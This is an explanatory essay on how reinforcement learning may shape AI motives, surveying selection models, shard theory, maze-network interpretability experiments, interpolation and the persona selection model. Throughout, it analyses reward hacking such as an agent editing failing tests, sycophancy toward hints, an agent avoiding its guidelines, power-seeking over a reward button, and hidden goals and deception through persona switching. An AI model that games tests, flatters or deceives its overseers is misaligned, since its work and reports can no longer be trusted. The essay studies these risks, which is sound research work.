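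Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a hint, supposedly from another person, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and trained each version of the model for 100 updates. They then gave each version wrong hints on 512 questions and measured how much the hints changed its answers.

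Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The grader never rewarded agreement itself, but agreeing often led to the correct answer. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess. The Price equation closely tracked the change in this sycophancy. The experiment supports the selection account's central mechanism, though in a model far smaller than the ones forecasters worry about. It doesn't show that the model wanted to please anyone, since "copy the hint" is a simple enough rule to be part of a kludge.

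### Skills that improve with practice

The selection equation treats $S$ and $D$ as fixed, but models get better at what they practise. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, builds a toy model that includes this improvement. It starts from the observation that a model can get reward without thinking about it, at the extreme by memorising a good action for every training situation. The slogan "reward is not the optimization target", which shard theory takes up, makes a similar point. The essay then examines when training would still favour reward-seeking reasoning.

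A simplified version for one training environment, with $S$ and $D$ now as chances of success that start above 0, is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(S-D), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = a\,p\,S(1-S), \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = b\,(1-p)\,D(1-D).$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how quickly each skill improves, a property the essay calls learnability. Each skill improves only as the model uses it, and both can eventually reach perfect performance. Reward-seeking can win because it works better at the start, or because the model gets better at it quickly enough to catch up.

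Suppose reward-seeking begins in 1% of attempts and succeeds 80% of the time, with no further improvement ($a = 0$), while direct attempts succeed 20% of the time at first. If $b = 1$, the direct skill catches up quickly, so reward-seeking rises to only about 2.3% of attempts before declining. If $b = 0.1$, reward-seeking passes 50% of attempts at around $t = 9$. The model then stops making direct attempts, and their success rate levels off at about 38%, although with enough practice it would have exceeded reward-seeking's 80%.

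### Why variety can favour general strategies

Real training uses many environments, and what a model learns in one can affect its behaviour in others. Knowing how to repair one program helps somewhat with a similar program and hardly at all with an essay, but the habit of asking what the grader will check could help with both tasks.

Suppose there are $N$ equally similar environments. Training in one changes the reward-seeking habit in each of the others by 20% as much, while direct skills do not transfer at all. The share of reward-seeking attempts then changes $1 + 0.2(N-1)$ times as fast as before, which is 10 times as fast with 46 environments. Speeding up the habit tenfold has the same effect on the outcome as slowing down direct learning tenfold, so reward-seeking now wins even with $b = 1$. This result depends on the difference in transfer, because if direct skills transferred just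 as well, adding environments would speed up both equally and, in this simplified version, leave the winner unchanged.

*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ in their starting skills and in how similar they are to one another. Reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. More environments could make up for a lower starting share of reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in that share required multiplying the number of environments by roughly the same factor.

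The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, adds up transfer effects in a simple way, and assumes that getting better at the task directly does not help a reward-seeker do it. Relaxing the last assumption would favour reward-seeking, since a model that knows what the grader rewards must still be able to produce it.

One commenter wanted the toy model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking replaces many separate skills, it could win even from a very low starting share, because it is easier to learn than all of them. But if it succeeds only by relying on the direct skills, learning it as well may not be worth the extra effort. Another commenter suggested that motives specific to a situation might make the best strategy there easier to find. For example, someone asked to write a proof may do better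 by caring about the proof than by wondering who will mark it.

A third objection, which seems the most important, is that things other than reward-seeking, such as arithmetic, are also useful in many environments. Varied training may well favour general strategies, but the strategy that spreads could be careful reasoning or a habit of following instructions. Reward-seeking has a special advantage only where thinking about the grader gets more reward than doing the task well, such as when the grader makes exploitable mistakes. Better graders would therefore reduce this advantage, however varied the training was.

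### From a toy model to measurement

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out to measure these pressures in real training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several RL set-ups. People who disagree about reward-seeking can test their arguments against such measurements.

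The framework also predicts that, for a fixed total amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Each added environment leaves less practice for skills that are useful only in the others, while a general strategy gets practice in all of them.

None of this shows how common reward-seeking is in current models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026), but vigji could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

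### Where the model starts

Selection can only strengthen patterns that already occur, so much depends on what a model tends to do before RL begins. Geodesic, a research group that studies this starting point, analysed a toy model in which training adjusts each strategy according to how much better than average it scores and how often the AI tries it. Rare patterns spread much more slowly in this toy model than in the replicator equation, where a pattern's frequency takes about as long to rise from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. In Geodesic's model with two strategies, the first rise takes about 92 times as long as the second.

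Common patterns also gain an advantage that their scores do not explain. If two strategies score equally well and a third scores worse, the one of the top two that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Luck also matters, because real training learns from a limited sample of attempts. When Geodesic made the two best strategies equally common at the start, different runs favoured different ones, depending on what the model happened to try first.

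In another toy example, a model can solve 80% of tasks honestly, while a hack always gets full marks. If hacking is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. Training in this example always leads to the highest-scoring strategy eventually.

Starting tendencies have a more lasting effect when training scores the alternatives equally, as it does with different motives that lead to the same behaviour. Geodesic simulated an aligned pattern and a misaligned one that act identically in training and differ only in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked the same throughout training, but the model later behaved well only in runs where the aligned pattern had started out more common. Geodesic does not claim to have shown that large language models work in a similar way, but if they do, what they learn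 in pretraining could determine their motives even when RL determines most of their behaviour.

### Change after selection

Mallen thinks the behavioral selection model is useful mainly for the short to medium term. It leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motivations. A model that thinks about its aims could reject some and extend others, as the software agent might if it noticed that it cares about passing tests only because working code passes them. This conclusion could affect what the agent does next even if no grader rewarded it.

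Human motives are a reason not to rely too much on selection when predicting what AI systems will want. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and children, but much of what they want comes from their culture. Mallen expects something similar among AI systems once they are stable enough to pass ideas on to one another. At present, they tend to lose track of what they are doing over very long stretches of work, and their errors often accumulate. Cultural change would be more likely if models had better memory, communicated more with their copies, kept learning after release, or had deliberate control over their own learning.

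Some of this change could still be a kind of selection. Suppose copies of the software agent leave notes for one another, and later copies follow the notes they find most useful. Patterns that lead to popular notes will then spread. An equation like the one above might still describe how they spread, but the advantage driving the spread would no longer be a difference in the grader's scores, and the developers might not know what had replaced it.

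## Shard theory: values as learned, context-dependent influences

On the selection account, training may produce a kludge, a collection of narrow aims that together earn high scores. Shard theory predicts that training usually produces something like this, and describes how each aim forms and when it affects behaviour. The AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022 as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, explains that they started from theories that the brain learns by prediction and reinforcement.

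In an interview with AXRP (2023), Pope called values "contextually-activated decision influences". Each one pushes decisions in a certain direction when the agent perceives or thinks about certain situations. Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes these influences, and the resulting values need not be about reward.

### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to want juice. At first the baby has only a few built-in reactions, such as grasping whatever touches its hand. Some juice reaches its mouth by luck, and a built-in circuit responds to the sugar with reward. The brain's learning process then strengthens what led to the juice, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. The baby now has a crude juice shard, which makes it grab any pouch it sees nearby.

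Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see and feel next, and so builds a model of the world. It learns that a juice pouch behind its back still exists. Once turning round or crawling has led to juice, reward strengthens those actions too. The shard then becomes active even when the baby only remembers where the juice is. Eventually the shard makes the baby more likely to choose whole plans that its world model predicts will end with juice.

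Pope and Turner call this "bidding" for plans, but a shard need not plan. Lawrence Chan explains the difference in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022). If remembering juice has tended to produce plans that lead to juice, learning will strengthen the baby's habit of remembering it at useful moments. Learning will not strengthen a trick the baby has never tried, even if it would work just as well.

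The theory explains more complicated values in the same way. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person has a friendship shard.

### Two shards in two contexts

Shard theory does not specify how shards combine, so the following formula is only an illustration. Let $v_i(a)$ be how much shard $i$ favours action $a$, and let $w_i(c)$ be how strongly context $c$ activates that shard. Each action gets a score, and higher scores make actions more likely:

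$$S(a,c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,v_i(a), \qquad P(a \mid c) = \frac{e^{S(a,c)}}{\sum_b e^{S(b,c)}}.$$

Suppose the software agent with the failing test suite has two shards. A passing shard gives 3 points to editing the tests and 1 to repairing the code. An honesty shard gives −2 to editing and 2 to repairing. An error message mainly activates the passing shard, and the company's guidelines mainly activate the honesty shard.

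| On the screen | Weight of passing shard | Weight of honesty shard | Score for editing | Score for repairing | Chance of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 77% |
| Company guidelines | 0.4 | 1 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 4% |

The agent's choice depends on what is on the screen, even if it has memorised the guidelines and editing would have the same consequences in both contexts. An agent that maximised one fixed utility function over outcomes would choose the same action in both.

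As in the control-loop account, news that the company will rerun the original tests or may cancel the project does not automatically affect the agent. The news matters only if it activates a shard or changes a prediction that an active shard responds to, as the older baby's juice shard responds to predicted juice.

Training changes the weights. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in context $c$ and gets reward $R$. REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, would then change the weight of each shard by

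$$\Delta w_i(c) = \eta R\,\Big[v_i(a) - \sum_b P(b \mid c)\,v_i(b)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The bracket compares how much the shard favours the chosen action with how much it favours the agent's actions on average. If the agent edits the tests while the error message is on the screen, with $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the passing shard's weight rises from 1 to about 1.05 and the honesty shard's falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. The chance of editing in that context rises from 77% to 84%. In this illustration, nothing changes when the guidelines are on the screen. A real network would probably carry some of the change over to similar contexts.

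A computation that was active before a reward can end up weaker, as the honesty shard did in the example. The common summary of shard theory, that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, is therefore too simple. Turner corrected an early essay on this point a few months after publishing it.

### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes two claims. The first is that agents trained with deep RL will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The second is that reward changes the agent's network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, rather than representing how good an outcome is, as a utility function does.

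Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one of them. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press comes just after the robot has dealt with rubbish, so it strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Once the robot works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but none of its learned tendencies favour this. It can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. If it wants the floor to be clean, it therefore has a reason not to press the button, much as a person who knows about addiction has a reason not to try cocaine.

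One objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every training level, training selects equally for agents that seek reward and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

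Chan accepts that reward is not always the target but thinks this argument weakens as training becomes broader. When an agent learns thousands of different tasks, few cues, such as red objects, will accompany reward in all of them. Agents that pursue an imperfect stand-in will lose some reward, so training will favour agents that pursue something very close to reward itself. Chan borrows Rohin Shah's comparison between treating reward as the target and Newtonian mechanics, which is a good approximation but fails in some important cases.

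In the discussion of Chan's essay, a defender of Turner's view answered that training reinforces only what an agent tries. If AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could earn a million points through a glitch that required 300 precise actions in a row, a policy that exploited the glitch would have by far the highest reward, but AlphaStar would almost certainly never find it by chance. This is a good argument about button-pressing and undiscovered glitches, but it is weaker against Chan's point, because an agent that thinks about what its grader wants can gain a little on many ordinary tasks without finding anything rare.

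Turner's essay also makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly from sampled attempts, without planning in a learned model of the environment. This excludes systems such as DeepMind's MuZero, which searches for moves with high predicted value. Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, as people care about pleasure, and acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward. The essay also leaves open what happens when RL starts from a language model, which already knows what reward is and may already think about it. RL could then strengthen that thinking. Partly for this reason, Turner has since come to consider reward optimisation more likely than in 2022.

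The essay also leaves open the possibility that models will hack their rewards, since a model whose patchwork of learned values includes getting tests to pass may edit the tests even if it doesn't value the score.

### The mouse and the cheese

The researchers who trained the coin runner also trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. For one of these networks, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top-right corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, tested this network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right, and in a few mazes it reached neither.

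Shard theory predicts that the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner depends on context. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: the walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Their statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese, so using the distances eliminated more than a third of the errors.

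The straight-line distance to the cheese had an effect even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. This fits shard theory well, because an agent that simply wanted cheese soon would respond only to walking distance, whereas this mouse seemed to respond to cheese that looked close. However, a separate analysis by Peli Grietzer found only weak evidence for this effect, though it found strong evidence for the effects of the other two distances.

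Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. About halfway through its processing, the network computes 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids that roughly correspond to the maze. In eleven of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these eleven grids with those computed for another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

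When the researchers changed a single entry in one grid to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching spot. This worked best for spots near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven grids, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted this difference from its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and the two edits could be combined without interfering with each other. Reversing the edits did not have the opposite effect, since adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese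 and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

These results support the claim that a trained network can contain several influences that researchers can change separately. They are weaker evidence for shard theory over its rivals. Any agent that goes to cheese has to represent where the cheese is, and a maximiser that valued both the cheese and the corner but disliked walking would also choose according to distance. The network is small and has no memory, so experiments on it can't test the later part of the juice story, in which shards influence plans.

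*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tested the role of context more directly by putting the same mouse in mazes without walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's movements when it was nearby, but had almost no effect from further away. The researchers expected information about distant cheese to disappear somewhere in the network. Instead, they could detect the presence of cheese with perfect accuracy in most layers and with 90% accuracy at the final one, wherever the mouse was. However, the cheese's effect on the later layers dropped sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. In terms of the formula, distance seems to lower a shard's weight without removing the information it uses. But mazes without walls are very unlike the training mazes, which might explain some of the behaviour.

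Mini and colleagues cite several experiments that made similar edits to language models, changing what a model writes by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity. These experiments show that artificially strengthening a direction in the network can influence behaviour. To support shard theory, an experiment would also have to show that ordinary contexts, such as an error message, strengthen that direction, and that the model's training explains which contexts do so.

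### From people to machines

Much of the case for shard theory comes from evidence about humans, so it depends on how similarly brains and artificial networks learn. Pope said on AXRP that both get most of their abilities by predicting what comes next, and that a smaller amount of RL then directs those abilities. Pope also cited studies in which a language model's internal activity predicted people's recorded brain activity as they processed the same text. This is reasonable evidence that the two represent language similarly, but it gives little reason to think they form values similarly.

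The theory also does not easily explain why twins who grow up apart tend to resemble each other in many preferences, since it holds that people learn their values from experience. Pope replied that genes can act through the reward circuits. Someone whose brain responds strongly to sugar will probably learn to like sweets, and someone who finds awe very rewarding may become religious. By default, Pope expects genes and environment to matter about equally for any given trait.

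An experiment on rats is harder to explain. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a substance that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, though their only experiences of it had been unpleasant. Pope proposes that a rat's genes set up a predictor of salty tastes, which learns where salt is and can make that place attractive when the body needs salt. This is plausible, but it means that an animal's reward history is not enough to predict what it will want. *Shard Theory*, a review of the human evidence, similarly finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local.

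Chan points out that shard theory could be right about AI even if it is wrong about people. A language model has no salt detector, so training may explain more of its values than experience explains of a rat's. But in that case, evidence for the theory has to come from AI systems, and the juice example is only an analogy.

### Nine claims and their weak points

Chan divides shard theory into nine claims, which can be judged separately:

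- Agents consist of shards.
- Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and not raw sensations.
- Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
- Reward is a poor description of what a trained agent pursues.
- Shards that plan will gain control over those that don't.
- An agent's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and little on the design of its network.
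- Designers can reliably shape those values by choosing which situations to reward and when.
- Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem, because designers can aim directly for good values even if the reward is imperfect.
- The theory describes human values well.

Chan's main complaint about the first three is that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding shards in a network. Without a precise definition, any policy $\pi$ can be described as a set of shards, one for each context, with a weight of 1 in that context and 0 elsewhere. If the shard for context $c$ favours each action by $\ln \pi(a \mid c)$, the formula above reproduces the policy exactly. This description fits every agent, so it predicts nothing, just like a utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does. Shard theory makes predictions only if a few shards cover many contexts and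 can be identified in advance from the training history.

The claim that designers can reliably shape an agent's values is also in tension with the claim that those values depend on the order of experiences. Chan describes a simple learner that expects every option to be bad and always takes the one that currently looks best. Once a route yields a reward, the learner will follow it forever. Designers could use this by arranging for the learner to find the right route first, but accidents of training can also shape what a system learns. When researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT with different random settings and the training examples in different orders, the copies handled new cases differently.

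Chan also describes small networks that learned a form of addition by combining waves of certain frequencies. One design used three to five main frequencies and another used up to fifty, which suggests that a network's design affects how it learns to add. Even with the same design and data, the choice of frequencies seemed to vary with the random starting numbers. All these networks could add, so this variation need not resemble a difference in values. But it is a reason for designers to check that a reward schedule produces the same values every time before they rely on it.

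### Shards that plan

Shards can become agents, so a collection of reflexes tied to contexts may not be safer than a single-minded maximiser. Chan describes a "be healthy" shard that plans ahead and steers a person away from the sweet shop. Because the person never sees the sweets, the shard for eating them is never activated or strengthened by reward. The "be healthy" shard therefore gains influence by controlling which contexts arise. If it keeps gaining strength while the sweets shard gains none, the chance that the person follows the sweets shard shrinks towards zero, as the share of a lower-scoring pattern does in the selection account.

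The software agent could do something similar to its honesty shard. Reading the guidelines lowers its chance of editing the tests from 77% to 4%. If its test-passing shard learned to plan, the agent might stop opening the guidelines, and a safety habit that had worked in every test would no longer activate. An agent like this might also try to control its own training. Pope, whom Turner quotes, thinks the rubbish-collecting robot would probably want control of the reward button, to prevent anyone from changing its values. Shard theory can therefore predict power-seeking even when it predicts that the agent doesn't want reward.

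Chan is unsure whether planning shards would take over or whether shards would merge and reconcile, perhaps by the kind of bargaining the equilibrium account describes. If the shards become a single consistent goal, shard theory mainly describes an earlier stage, though it would still help explain which goal the agent ends up with.

### What would count against the account

Researchers could test the account by controlling when a model is rewarded for a behaviour. For example, they could reward a software agent for editing tests in projects written in one programming language and penalise it for doing so in others. Before testing the agent on new projects, they would write down which project features should activate the habit and how strongly. They would then vary these features while keeping the consequences of editing the same, and make sure the agent knew the consequences had not changed.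 If its choices depended on the consequences rather than the features, a single goal would explain them better than a set of shards.

Shard theory would also be hard to defend if researchers could not find separate influences inside capable models. Weakening the influence that leads an agent to edit tests should reduce test editing where that influence is normally active and leave most other behaviour unchanged. If every such intervention changed behaviour everywhere, "shard" would describe the network's behaviour as a whole rather than a distinct influence within it.

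The definition of a reward optimizer suggests a separate test of Turner's claim about reward. Researchers could offer a model the choice between a high score with the task left undone and a finished task with no score. If models trained with ordinary RL reliably took the score, across many kinds of task and without instructions to maximise it, then reward would have become their target. That would refute Turner's prediction but leave much of shard theory intact, since a desire for reward could itself be a shard that is active in almost every context.

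## Interpolation: agents as blends of the behaviour they were trained on

The interpolation account explains an agent's behaviour by the examples it learned from, most of which people wrote, whereas shard theory traces a model's values to what its training rewarded. On the interpolation account, an agent in a new situation combines patterns from similar situations in its training, so its behaviour should resemble something that people, or characters in their stories, have already done.

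Arguments for the account often run three claims together:

- Neural networks fit a function to their training examples and use it to fill the gaps between them.
- Language models reproduce the kinds of agents that wrote their training text or appear in it.
- The goals of AI systems will therefore stay close to human goals.

Each claim could be true while the next is false. For example, a network that predicts house prices interpolates between its training examples without imitating anyone, and a model that imitates people well could imitate a murderer.

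### Filling the gaps

The simplest kind of interpolation is a weighted average. Let $y_i$ be what an agent did in training case $i$. Its behaviour in a new case $x$ is then

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(x) = 1,$$

where the weight $w_i(x)$ is larger the closer case $i$ is to the new one.

Suppose a software agent edited the tests in 40% of training tasks with two hours left and in 10% of those with eight hours left. Let the weights be inversely proportional to distance. For a task with four hours left, the two-hour case gets a weight of 2/3 and the eight-hour case gets 1/3, so the agent edits the tests

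$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 40\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10\% = 30\%$$

of the time. A straight line through the two training cases also gives 30%. With ten hours left, however, the weighted average gives 16% and the line gives 0%. The training cases fit both rules equally well, so they cannot show which one the agent has learned.

A weighted average also always falls within the range of its examples, here 10% to 40%. If networks worked this way, no AI system could do anything more extreme than the examples it was trained on.

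Real networks are more flexible. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an online dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist notes that a moderately large network divides its inputs into more regions than there are atoms in the universe. Almost none of these regions contains a training example, so in principle the network could do anything there. Yet when a small network was trained on 80% of the possible sums on a "clock" with 59 hours, where 0 follows 58, it got the remaining sums right.

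Averaging the answers to neighbouring sums would fail for addition on a clock numbered 0 to 58. On this clock, 30 + 28 gives 58 and 30 + 30 gives 1. The average of 58 and 1 is 29.5, but 30 + 29 gives 0. If you place the numbers around a clock face, the point halfway between 58 and 1 is 0. The small networks that Chan describes, which add by combining waves, in effect place numbers on circles. Blending can therefore work on the features a network has learned even when it fails on the raw inputs.

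### The convex hull

A stricter definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training examples, the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\text{Hull}(X) = \Big\{\sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. (Researchers also speak of an "interpolation regime" when a network fits all its training examples perfectly, which is a separate matter.)

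Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that new examples almost never fall inside the hull when each example is described by more than about 100 numerical features. To be inside the hull, an example must be within the range of the training examples on every feature. Given 999 training examples, a new one falls outside their range on a single feature only if it is the highest or lowest of the 1,000, which has a probability of 0.2%. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that it is within range on all of them is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5%. The chance that it is inside the hull is even lower, because the hull also excludes unusual combinations of ordinary values.

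Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ examples are needed when points are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

The strict definition also fails when images are represented by learned features. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and examined the 512 numbers it uses to summarise each image. When they kept 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers handle such test images well, so their success cannot depend on staying inside the hull.

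But a point outside the hull can still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images lie much closer to the hull than images with random pixels do. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that the hull should be drawn in a different space. A network's activity may follow a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. Points on such a surface can be like towns on a curved road, where one town may lie between two others along the road but not on the straight line that joins them.

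To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in this smaller space nearly all test images fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half did. An image's distance to the nearest training example predicted much better than hull membership whether the network would classify it correctly.

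Compression can make points look more enclosed than they are. Balestriero and colleagues showed that popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions place corners of a cube among the others, even though no corner lies in the convex hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression did keep the information the classifiers needed for their task, but those classifiers were small networks that sorted digits and simple pictures.

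The defensible version of the interpolation claim is that a network's behaviour in a new case depends on how close the case is to its training in the features the network uses. Forecasting with this claim requires identifying those features in advance. For example, running a national electricity grid may be similar to running a small server in the commands it requires, but very different in the damage a mistake could do.

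### From simulators to personas

For language models, the important features may include what kind of person is speaking. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a model that has only been pretrained is a simulator. Modelling a speaker's beliefs and aims helps predict how a speech continues, so a good predictor learns to produce many different characters. The model need not share their aims, just as the laws of physics govern everything a chess player does without having the aim of winning. A simulator will continue a story about a saint or a poisoner, depending on how the story begins.

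This view gives a reason not to treat the simulator as an agent that wants to predict text. Pretraining scores each prediction against existing text and does not score its effects, so it does not reward a model for making future text easier to predict.

In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a related account that describes a chatbot as playing a role. On the simulator view, characters are short-lived, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that in models that have been through later training, the helpful assistant is now a stable character with its own values and traits.

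Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned these ideas into a theory of how training changes behaviour. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and do not claim that the basic idea is original. In their model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas: real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL) then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Users of an AI assistant mostly interact with this character.

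The theory predicts the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond in that way. If the model gives response $y$ to input $x$, and training reinforces it, each character $c$ becomes more or less likely roughly as Bayes' rule would suggest:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose the software agent's model allows for three characters, and training reinforces one occasion on which the agent edited the tests without permission. With invented numbers, the result is:

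| Character | Probability before | Chance of editing the tests | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious engineer | 90% | 2% | 30% |
| Corner-cutter | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 60% | 10% |

The saboteur is now ten times as likely as before, and saboteurs do other harmful things that this training never rewarded. If the instructions had included editing the tests, all three characters would have complied about equally often, so the probabilities would have barely changed. According to the theory, this is why inoculation prompting works. Anthropic's analogy is the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

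The example also shows that the theory could easily explain opposite results. With fewer saboteurs and more corner-cutters at the start, the same training would produce an agent that is merely careless. To make a real prediction, researchers need to estimate from the pretraining text, before they train the model, how common each character is and how it behaves.

### Evidence for the persona selection model

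Some of the best evidence comes from models that learned a behaviour without practising it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had trained on no examples of doing so. Learning a fact about a character explains this result, but reinforcement of past behaviour does not.

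Narrow training can also have broad effects. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for most of the 1880s. Such names are evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.

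AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as human, too. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason for a grader to have rewarded this, but a human shopkeeper might naturally say it. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this is poor evidence that the model had one, but better evidence that it drew on fiction to fill in the details.

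Researchers have found directions of activity inside language models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. These directions are active both when the Assistant shows the trait and when a person in the pretraining text does, and strengthening one makes the Assistant show the trait more. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can read the emotion in a text from a model's activity as accurately before instruction training as after it. Instruction training rearranged representations of emotion that the model already had.

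This fits the theory but may overstate the support for it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find the old ones.

Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the underlying model. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C may have a character say so while still trying to make the character believable. This explanation is fair for arithmetic slips, but researchers could use it to dismiss almost any evidence against the theory. Before relying on it, they should show separately that the model lacks the relevant ability.

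### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in an AI assistant. On what they call the operating system view, the model runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes and might one day take it off. Anyone who fully understood the Assistant could predict what the system would do if the operating system view is right, but could still be badly surprised if the shoggoth view is right.

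The pessimist in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* defends something like the shoggoth view by imagining a captured alien who has to act in a play. The alien may learn to play an obedient character perfectly, but that wouldn't show that the alien itself is obedient. The optimist replies that the alien had goals before it learned its lines, whereas a network acquires whatever goals it has through training. This removes the main reason for assuming a hidden actor, though training could still create one.

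A simpler mechanism could also have a goal that no character shares. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the system deceives its users although none of its characters is lying. Marks and colleagues call such a switching mechanism a router. A test for dishonest characters could miss this deception.

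Outside conversations, trained models still behave mostly like text predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. One might expect a hidden agent with strong goals of its own to show them in such cases.

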